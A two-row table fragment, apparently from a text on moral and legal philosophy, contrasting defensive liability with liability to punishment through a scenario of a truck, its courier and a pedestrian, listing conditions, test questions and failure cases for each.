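| Defensive liability | A stop that works while the threat is live, notice to those who take on risk, and a rule for the risk that remains | Can someone within reach stop the truck without injuring anyone, and did the courier have a real chance to refuse the trip? | The only way to save the pedestrian is to crash the truck with the courier inside |
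| Liability to punishment | Duties assigned in advance, a known standard of care, and records of who knew what | Could a prosecutor prove which duty a person breached, and what that person knew at the time? | Each person knew part of the danger, so a court convicts no one or convicts the person nearest the crash |
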